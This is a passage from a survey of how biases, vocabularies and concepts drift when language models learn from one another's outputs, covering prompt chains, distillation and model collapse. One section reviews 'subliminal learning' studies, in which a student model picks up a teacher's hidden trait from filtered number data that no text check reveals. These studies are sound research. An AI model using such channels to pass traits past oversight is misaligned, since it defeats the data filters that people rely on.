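Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, assume that a model learning from prompts acts as a maximiser, whereas Zhu and Griffiths treat it as a sampler. They argue that a long chain of maximisers ends with a single hypothesis that the prior favours over similar alternatives. If each generation must also pass a check, the chain ends with a favoured hypothesis among those that pass.

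This is better seen as a tendency than a law. In the earlier circle example, maximisers settled on the grouping they favoured when names were 70% reliable, but kept switching between groupings at 90%. Cui and Yu's results also suggest that neither assumption fits every model and task.

To test the argument, Ren and colleagues used a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. From a few examples, a model wrote a rule, such as "A turns it on, B does not, C is undetermined". In a new prompt, the model used that rule to produce more examples, and the next generation inferred its own rule from them. There are 243 possible rules for five objects. Over the generations, the model's probabilities narrowed to almost a single rule.

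The researchers then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The chains drifted toward rules in which the screen does not turn on the light, and they drifted faster when this hint was stronger. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, five of the six versions of the hint led to near certainty in such rules.

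In a further experiment, each chain started with eight examples that fitted two rules, one that included the screen being off and one that didn't. In some chains, each generation only copied the last. In others, each generation checked its rule against the original eight examples and revised it. Either the model did the checking itself or a separate program gave it the examples that the rule got wrong. The table shows how many of the eight examples the final rule explained, and how often that rule included the screen being off.

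| Model | Copying only | Model checks itself | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 (70%) | 7.0 (40%) | 7.7 (80%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 (80%) | 6.6 (95%) | 7.4 (100%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 (90%) | 7.0 (60%) | 7.5 (90%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 (20%) | – | 6.5 (30%) |

Checking the rules made them more accurate, especially when a program did the checking. Like mixing the original labels into self-distillation, checking gives each generation access to the original evidence again.

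But the program's checks did not reduce the bias about the screen, and with three of the four models it became more common. The rule fitted the eight examples equally well whether or not it listed the screen as a cause, so the checks could not detect the bias. The researchers wanted this bias to grow, to see whether they could steer the chain. An unwanted bias that no check covers could grow in the same way.

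The researchers found a similar effect without planting a bias. In each generation, a model invented acronyms using the previous generation's as examples. When half of the initial acronyms were common words, that share rose to 96%, but it stayed at 50% when the researchers filtered out common words before passing the acronyms on. When the initial share was 10%, it rose to 44% without the filter and 22% with it.

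### Texts that forget where they started

Ordinary text also drifts when models pass it on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave six models 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts. In each chain, a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and its output became the input for the next step. After each of 50 steps, the researchers measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

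They describe the drift in terms of *attractors*, values toward which chains move from many different starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}.$$

The attractor is at $I/(1-s)$, and its strength is $1-s$. For example, if $I = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$ for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1, the attractor is at 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. After another 50 steps, they should reach 0.46 and about 0.52, closer to the attractor.

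Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, probably because a model's own tendencies affect the output more when the task is less constrained. The direction of drift also depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

Strength in this sense measures how little the final text depends on the starting text, not how similar the final texts are to each other. If the final values were random and unrelated to the initial ones, $s$ would be 0 and the strength would be 1. The method also allows only one attractor for each combination of model, task and property, although the two Llama models' texts split into a more positive group and a less positive one.

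After one step on the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. This is the clearest practical finding, and it does not depend on the straight lines. Perez and colleagues argue that developers who test only single answers could choose the wrong model for a system in which models process each other's outputs. The researchers did not measure categories, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model's concepts drift in the same way as its tone.

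### Vocabularies made by people, models and mixed pairs

Since communication helped people and small networks keep useful distinctions, it might do the same for language models. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of copies of Llama 3 70B, and 15 pairs of one person and one model, over only one generation. Each pair learned random words for 15 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number. The partners used the words to communicate, then each named all 27 possible pictures.

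People found the words hard to remember and reproduced only about 10% of them after training. The model, which had the whole vocabulary in its prompt, reproduced 45%. In the communication task, one partner named a picture and the other picked it out of four. Pairs of people improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth, while pairs of models succeeded early but did not improve further.

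The resulting vocabularies differed in several ways:

- People used a different word for more of the pictures. On average, 84% of their words were unique, compared with 62% for pairs of models.
- People's words were shorter.
- The models kept to a more fixed order of word parts, while people varied the order and used several forms for the same feature.

Communication usually prevents people's vocabularies from losing this many words. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models' instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak, or that the models learned to rely on which pictures appeared together. If two pictures with the same name are rarely among the same four options, sharing a name rarely causes errors. Scattered categories may have caused few errors in Zhang and colleagues' colour game for a similar reason.

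The vocabularies of mixed pairs were closer to people's than to models' in length, variety and number of unique words. Mixed pairs communicated less successfully, averaging 66% correct, and their languages were less structured than those of model pairs. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs thought their partner was human. The model seems to have adapted to people more than they adapted to it, which suggests that regular contact with people could help keep a model's vocabulary human-like. But the experiment was short and used only one model, and the researchers compared the form of the words and how many were unique, not which pictures people and models grouped together.

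In an earlier experiment with models alone, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that repeated learning and use made the languages more structured. In the more recent *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents have fixed weights and build up signals through memory within a single run instead of passing them to new agents. In *GlossoGen* (2026), teams of models develop a language over 14 rounds before newcomers join. How well the newcomers learn the language depends on the model.

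### What a message loses and what a learner never grasps

A distinction can disappear from a prompt chain because the message left it out or because the learner never understood it. The colour chains can only partly separate these explanations. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, from November 2026, separates them more fully for knowledge of how to do a task.

Agents based on six recent models played 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as having to match two dials to a pattern of lamps before pressing a button. Each attempt, called a life, received a score from 0 to 5. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The games' designers had fitted the complete rules into notes of that length, and agents that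 received those notes got nearly perfect scores. Therefore, neither the length limit nor an inability to follow the rules can explain a low score.

The table gives average scores, taken over the last four lives for the chain and the single agent. The loss in the chain is the difference between the single agent's score and the chain's. The difference between the single agent's score and that of agents who were told the rules measures what the single agent never worked out.

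| Model | No information | Chain with notes | Single agent | Told the rules | Lost in the chain | Never worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 2.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 2.49 |
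| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 2.67 |

The four weaker models lost far more from failing to work out the rules than from passing them on, while the two strongest lost about the same amount from each.

Two further kinds of chain show why knowledge is lost as it is passed on. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its ordinary chain scored 1.65. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of all earlier lives, the score rose to 3.47, although the notes were no longer than before. When each new agent received the full record instead of a note, the score was 4.29, about the same as the 4.24 of a single agent. Replacing the agent therefore did not lower the score. Shortening the record to a note lowered it somewhat, but most of the loss came from repeated summarising, in which each note was based on the previous one. The same was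 true of GPT-6 Astra. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated summarising accounted for only 40% of the loss.

The notes help explain this. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, when a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. When a note left a rule out, the next one included it only 14% of the time. When a note got a rule wrong, the next one corrected it 16% of the time and repeated the mistake 60% of the time. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and the observations that would reveal them are lost before any agent can combine them.

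A distinction between categories could disappear in the same way if no learner sees enough examples to notice it. Asking the agents for more careful notes helped little, but giving the writers the original record recovered much of the loss. In a similar video game experiment that the paper cites, chains of people did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. The models' results could differ because the people had two lives each instead of one, and because many of the models' games had rules that take more than one life to work out.

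## What a student model keeps of its teacher's concepts

Distillation, unlike a prompt chain, changes the learner's weights. The teacher's soft labels show which categories it treats as similar, so a student could in principle learn its teacher's concepts as well as its answers.

### Similarity in the wrong answers

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs into dogs, wolves and cars. It gives each category a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, its probability is

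$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Say a photo of a husky scores 10 for dog, 6 for wolf and 0 for car, while a photo of a pug scores 10, 3 and 1.

| Photo | Kind of label | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Single answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
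| Husky | Soft label, $T = 1$ | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| Husky | Soft label, $T = 4$ | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Pug | Single answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pug | Soft label, $T = 1$ | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Pug | Soft label, $T = 4$ | 78% | 14% | 8% |

The teacher's single answer is the same for the photo of the husky and the photo of the pug. Its soft labels also give "wolf" a higher probability than "car" for both photos, and give "wolf" a higher probability for the husky than for the pug.

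For each photo, training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the student's probability for that class and the label's. If the student starts with a probability of 1/3 each for dog, wolf and car, the single answer "dog" lowers the scores for wolf and car equally, because both gaps are 0.33. With the husky's soft label at $T = 4$, the gap is only 0.08 for wolf but 0.28 for car, so the score for wolf falls much less than the score for car.

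A teacher that samples its answers would eventually convey the same information, but slowly. At $T = 1$, it would call the husky a wolf about once in 56 tries and a car about once in 22,000.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed raising the softmax temperature so that a student could learn from the small probabilities its teacher gives to wrong answers. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities.

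They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, presumably because the soft labels showed how much other digits looked like a 3. Most of its mistakes arose because training had made it answer "3" too rarely. When the researchers corrected for this, it recognised 98.6% of them. They chose the size of the correction using the test images, which inflates the 98.6% figure but does not affect the 87%.

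More recent experiments confirm that the wrong answers matter. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on different fractions of their teacher's training images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, the collection of small photographs in 100 classes. "Evenly softened" labels shift a little probability from the correct answer equally to all the wrong ones.

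| Share of the images | Correct labels | Evenly softened labels | Teacher's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 36% | 61% |
| 40% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| 100% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

Spreading some of the label's probability evenly over the wrong answers hardly helped, so the benefit depends on which wrong answers get the probability. Students also gained less when they learned only the teacher's top answers. When students trained on few images, part of their gain must have come from the teacher's soft labels passing on some of what it had learned from the rest of the images.

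Different teachers seem to learn much the same similarities between classes. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that small and large networks ranked the wrong answers in broadly the same order. But the larger networks gave the wrong answers more even probabilities, which makes the differences between those probabilities harder for a student to learn.

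The similarities a student learns from its teacher need not match the ones people see. If a teacher model represents lizards as similar to plants because both are often green, the student will learn that similarity from the teacher's soft labels.

### How closely students match their teachers

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that students with the same architecture as their teachers often did better than the teachers, though such a student could in principle copy its teacher exactly. Each student started from new random weights and learned from both the correct labels and the previous network's outputs. The researchers repeated this for several generations, with smaller gains each time. Lanzillotta and colleagues put the gain on CIFAR-100 at about 1.3 percentage points.

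Furlanello and colleagues also tested a version of distillation in which they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, so that a picture of a husky might get a higher probability for "car" than for "wolf". Lanzillotta and colleagues cite this work as evidence that similarity between classes cannot explain all the benefits of distillation. Better accuracy therefore does not prove that a student has learned which classes its teacher treats as similar.

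A more direct measure is *fidelity*, the share of new examples to which student and teacher give the same top answer. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found it surprisingly low on CIFAR-100, where students with the same architecture as their teacher agreed with it on about 77% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best method reached 86%. A small network that learned digits matched its teacher over 99% of the time.

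Even these figures overstate how much the students copied. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because accurate networks give the same correct answer on most inputs.

Stanton and colleagues traced the problem mainly to training. In one experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it trained on, and training more than 16 times as long raised this to 83%. But agreement rose to nearly 100% when they set the student's starting weights to a mixture of 37.5% the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones. The student was therefore able to match its teacher almost completely, but ordinary training did not find the weights needed to do so.

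Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that students never matched their teachers perfectly, but that students that matched more closely gained more from distillation. The link looks weaker for language models. In tests of mathematical and commonsense reasoning, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation increased agreement with the teacher, but that agreement did not correlate significantly with how well the students did.

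Errors in copying can also affect a student's confidence. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation adds systematic distortions regardless of the teacher's quality. In a chain of models, a student's distorted probabilities would become the next student's soft labels.

The distillation method may also affect which distinctions survive. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own text and the teacher provides probabilities for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) predicts that this will align the student with its teacher on things the student already tends to write, rather than on everything the teacher can do. If so, training would do little to correct a student that never makes a particular distinction.

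Fidelity is only a rough measure of how well a student keeps its teacher's concepts, because it counts all disagreements equally. One student might disagree with its teacher mainly about huskies and wolves, while another with the same fidelity confuses dogs with cars. The second has lost much more of the teacher's way of grouping things.

### A teacher fitted to human judgments

Since soft labels pass on the teacher's sense of which things are similar, a teacher that judges similarity more as humans do should make its students more human-like. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested this with networks that process images. These networks are good at telling apart similar things, such as breeds of dog, but often fail to capture broad relations. For example, one network placed images of lizards close to images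 of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

The human data came from a collection called THINGS, in which people saw images of three objects and chose the odd one out. There were 1,854 objects in all. The method had three steps:

1. **Fitting the teacher.** The researchers took a large existing network, which represents each image as a list of numbers $x$. They learned a transformation $x' = Wx + b$ that made similarities between the lists predict people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept the transformation from changing the original similarities more than necessary.
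2. **Making new examples.** The teacher grouped the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, into broad clusters. The researchers drew sets of three, with two photos from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave each set a soft label.
3. **Training the students.** Several other image networks adjusted their weights to match these soft labels, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

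The soft labels here describe similarity directly. Suppose the teacher gives a dog and a wolf a similarity of 4, and a car a similarity of 1 to each of them. At $T = 1$, the soft-label formula turns these into a 91% chance that the dog and wolf belong together, making the car the odd one out, and a 4.5% chance for each of the other pairs.

The teacher predicted 61.7% of people's choices in THINGS, close to the 66.7% limit set by disagreement among people. To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of comparison. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

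| Comparison | Original networks | After learning from the teacher | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–58%, with one at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were in the broad comparisons, where the original networks had been weakest. The students could score higher than people because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

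The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. In the broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Images of animals, including the lizards, moved closer together. The students did better on ordinary tasks, such as classifying images after seeing one example per category, where they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

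This is strong evidence that distillation can move a model's concepts toward human ones, because students built in different ways improved on several kinds of similarity task, not only the one they had trained on. But the movement came from human judgments that the researchers put into the teacher, so the result doesn't show that the students had a human-like bias of their own, or that they would have moved this way with an ordinary teacher.

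Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how closely similarities in the model matched those people see, but their experiment also covers only one step from teacher to student. Furlanello and colleagues ran several generations but scored them on accuracy. Measuring the match with people over several generations would show whether human-like similarities survive repeated distillation. If the theories of self-distillation and deep linear networks apply, broad divisions, such as that between animals and vehicles, should last longer than finer ones.

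How similar two things seem to people also depends partly on context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe. Letting context change a model's similarities improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and it helped both the original networks and Muttenthaler's human-aligned versions. A student that has learned one fixed set of similarities has therefore learned only part of how people group things.

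### Passing on a way of generalising

A teacher might also pass on its inductive bias, which would affect how the student handles cases that neither has seen. The digit experiment provides weak evidence of this. The large network was trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, while the small one was trained only on unshifted images. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the soft labels had taught the small network some of what the large one had learned from the shifts.

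Distillation can also work between networks of different designs. Furlanello and colleagues used a DenseNet to teach ResNets, another kind of image network, and the ResNets outperformed their teacher. The students gained something useful from the DenseNet, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it was the teacher's bias.

Comparing networks' internal representations gives a better indication. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. Students of the same teacher resembled each other much more than networks trained on correct labels did, even though the students started from different random weights and saw only the teacher's outputs. In language models, however, distilled students were often less similar to their teacher on this measure than models trained without the teacher.

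McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a bias more directly in a 2025 paper on language learning. Their teacher was a Bayesian model rather than a network, and its explicit prior over artificial languages favoured those with short definitions. They used this prior to generate practice languages for a neural network. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network learned one language, and the researchers adjusted the original's starting weights according to how well the copy predicted new strings. The resulting network learned new languages from few examples, about as well as a Bayesian learner and much better than an ordinary network.

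Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, disputed that the network had acquired a prior. They make three main arguments:

- A prior affects how a learner weighs every hypothesis against the data. McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting weights, and afterwards it trained in the usual way, with nothing to favour simple languages.
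- The network trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let it train for longer, it overfitted, most clearly on languages with many possible strings.
- The original score considered only the 25 most common strings in a language, many of which the network had probably seen.

To test the last point, they used a language in which some number of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aabb*. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 *a*'s, the network had a perfect score on the original measure. But it stopped at the right point only for strings with up to 38 *a*'s, and stopped too early on longer ones. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

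Part of this dispute is about the word "prior". Better starting weights give a network an inductive bias in the broad sense, and this network handled strings more than twice as long as any in its training examples. But the evidence that the bias fades with further training is a serious objection to calling it a Bayesian prior. The fading also matters for chains, because a new student with random weights would have to learn the bias only from its teacher's outputs.

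### Traits in data that never mention them

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can also learn a trait from outputs that have no apparent connection to it. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any answers that referred to owls and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect *subliminal learning* and found that it occurred mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same weights.

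The explanation depends on a network using the same weights for many purposes. For example, a tiny model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, both initially 0. Its preference for owls is $a$, and one of its number outputs is $a + b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ to 0.1, which also raises the number output to 0.1.

A student with the same starting weights now learns to produce 0.1 for the number output. Gradient descent, which changes each weight according to its effect on the error, raises $a$ and $b$ equally until each is 0.05. The student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls without any data about owls. If the student were a different model, its number output might be $b - a$. Learning to produce 0.1 would then change $a$ to −0.05, slightly reducing the student's preference for owls.

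The general argument has the same form. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be a table of how much each visible output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's visible outputs have then changed by about $J\delta$. If the student starts from the same weights and minimises the squared difference from these outputs, its first training step is

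$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The result cannot be negative. If the teacher's new trait affected the visible outputs at all, the student moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction. If $\delta$ was a training step toward the trait, the student's first step also moves it toward the trait, provided both steps are small.

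This suggests that a student can learn more than its training data visibly contain. A person who reads the numbers can check whether they mention owls, but not whether training a student to match them would change a weight that also affects how favorably it describes owls.

The argument covers only the first small training step, so *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether it holds throughout training. The networks had ten outputs for digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

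The push toward recognising digits was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means that two training steps point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. But it was positive in 78% of steps, so it added up. When the researchers removed this part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the gradient argument explains the result. Removing the push isn't a practical remedy, because one needs examples of the trait to know what to remove. A milder method, which kept the student close to its original outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

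The digit experiment is especially relevant to concepts because the student learned a set of human categories from outputs unrelated to them.

### When hidden traits get through

A student can pick up a teacher's trait only if the trait affects the outputs that the student sees. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned only from its answers about digits. With convolutional networks, a common design for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. With a small network of a simpler kind, the student confused the two items 41% as often as the teacher, and wider versions passed on less. A quantum neural network passed on about 95%. When students could instead match the teacher's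 extra outputs on random images, transfer was strong unless the teacher had moved very far from the shared starting weights.

These results may also explain why Stanton and colleagues found no gain in fidelity when students started from their teacher's initial weights. Those students learned directly from the teacher's category outputs, so they didn't have to rely on a weak signal in other data.

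In language models, the trace seems to be concentrated in a few places. Schrodi and colleagues found that it lies mainly in *divergence tokens*, the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next words or digits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how strongly each token in a training example favoured a trait over its absence, and found that five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total.

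*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined what the student learns from such traces. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires much the same shift, and with it the preference for cats. When the researchers undid the shift in a trained student, over half of the new preference disappeared.

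This also helps explain which traits transfer and between which models. In tests with 16 animals, researchers could not create some preferences, such as those for giraffes or frogs, by adding the shift directly, and those preferences did not pass to the student either. Adding a shift taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, so training an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers would be unlikely to produce that shift.

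It is less certain how common the effect is in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which trains a model with fewer computing resources by leaving its weights fixed and learning a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transferred preference when doing so.

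The context in testing also had to match the context in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and each training prompt included Qwen's standard opening instructions. When the test prompts included the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without them, the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before training.

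Both studies used fairly small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found more consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply.

If every model in a chain starts from the same base model, a teacher could pass on a trait that no filter on the text would catch. If the models start from different base models, most of what a student learns should come from the visible content. The experiments with language models have mainly measured simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so it is still unclear whether the boundaries between a language model's categories can shift in the same way.

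## Language models trained on their own text

Text that one model writes for another can contain traits that no reader would notice. Because the text is finite, it also omits some of what the model could have written. When each model in a chain trains on the previous one's text, these omissions can accumulate and lead to model collapse.

### How rare words disappear

Suppose a model writes 1,000 words, picking each one at random with fixed probabilities. The next model counts the words, uses the counts as its own probabilities, and writes 1,000 words for the model after it. A word with probability $q$ is missing from a sample of $M$ words with probability

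$$(1-q)^M.$$

If a word is missing from even one generation's text, its count is zero and no later model can write it. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared.

| Original share of the text | Expected uses in 1,000 words | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | Almost 0% | 18% | 99% |
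| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 99.99% |

In the long run only one word is left. Chance decides which one, as in the coin-flip chains that got stuck at all heads or all tails, and each word's probability of surviving equals its original share. A chain can therefore collapse without any inductive bias.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the effect and explained it with a case like this one. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Besides limited sample size, they identify two other causes: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training may favour some solutions over others, which is called inductive bias.

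They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later model was trained on continuations written by the previous one. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points when the later models saw none of the original text, but the increase was minor when every generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

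Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also some that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The method used to generate the text may have contributed to the narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of picking words in proportion to their probabilities, so common wording gained an advantage in every generation. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proved that if a model samples at a low temperature, which exaggerates its preferences, a single output takes over, starting from almost any point.

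### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, each generation's text mostly or entirely replaced what came before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is unrealistic because new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old. They trained chains of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when each new model was trained only on its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when each was trained on all the stories so far, including the originals.

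GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so keeping the first dataset preserves whatever is in it, whether or not people wrote it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a chain of linear regressions, in which every batch of generated data adds fresh random errors. Let the first model's error be 1. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another 1. If batches accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, and its errors add at most $1/i^2$. The total can never exceed

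$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

| Training data | Error added in generation $i$ | Total after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| As much data as in the last row, but all from the latest model | $1/i$ | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Everything so far | At most $1/i^2$ | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the middle row, more data slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it. Stopping it requires keeping the original data in the training set, just as repeated self-distillation required keeping the original labels.

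Models can still lose some distinctions even when their average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate photographs of faces, and the faces became less varied even when the data accumulated. They still differed in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

### What counts as collapse

Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some concern average error, others the loss of variety or of rare cases, and one concerns how much a model gains from additional data. In an earlier study of generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because error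 had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped rising.

Different failures can also get mixed up in a single proof. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation fits a bell curve to a sample from the previous one, the curve drifts further and further from the original while its spread shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders, which is unrelated to losing rare values.

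They consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely, because developers keep their old data and improve its quality. They also calculate that in a chain like the one with 1,000 words, the time until only one word remains grows in proportion to the sample size. With the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun.

This does little to protect rare words. A word that a model is expected to use once per training set has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations, whether the set contains a thousand words or a trillion, although fewer words are that rare in a larger set. Schaeffer and colleagues expect real data to lose some rare cases, but they can't say how many or how quickly. They also know of no research linking measures other than average error to whether new data are added to earlier data or replace them.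 That gap matters a great deal for human concepts, because a model could lose many small categories with hardly any change in its average error.

The newest theoretical work examines how little outside data is enough to prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) found that a single data point from the true source can be enough for a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve. The Tom's Guide article *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports on what appears to be the published version, from May 2026, and adds that one point is enough even when the amount of generated data is almost limitless.

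This guarantee can be weak. Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and each model estimates that chance from 100 flips generated by the previous model plus one new flip of the real coin. The real flip keeps the chain from getting stuck at all heads or all tails, but in the long run the estimate is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With ten real flips per generation, the estimate typically stays within about 11 percentage points of the truth. A chain can therefore avoid collapse and still be very inaccurate. This fits with *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied.

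### The proposal from language evolution

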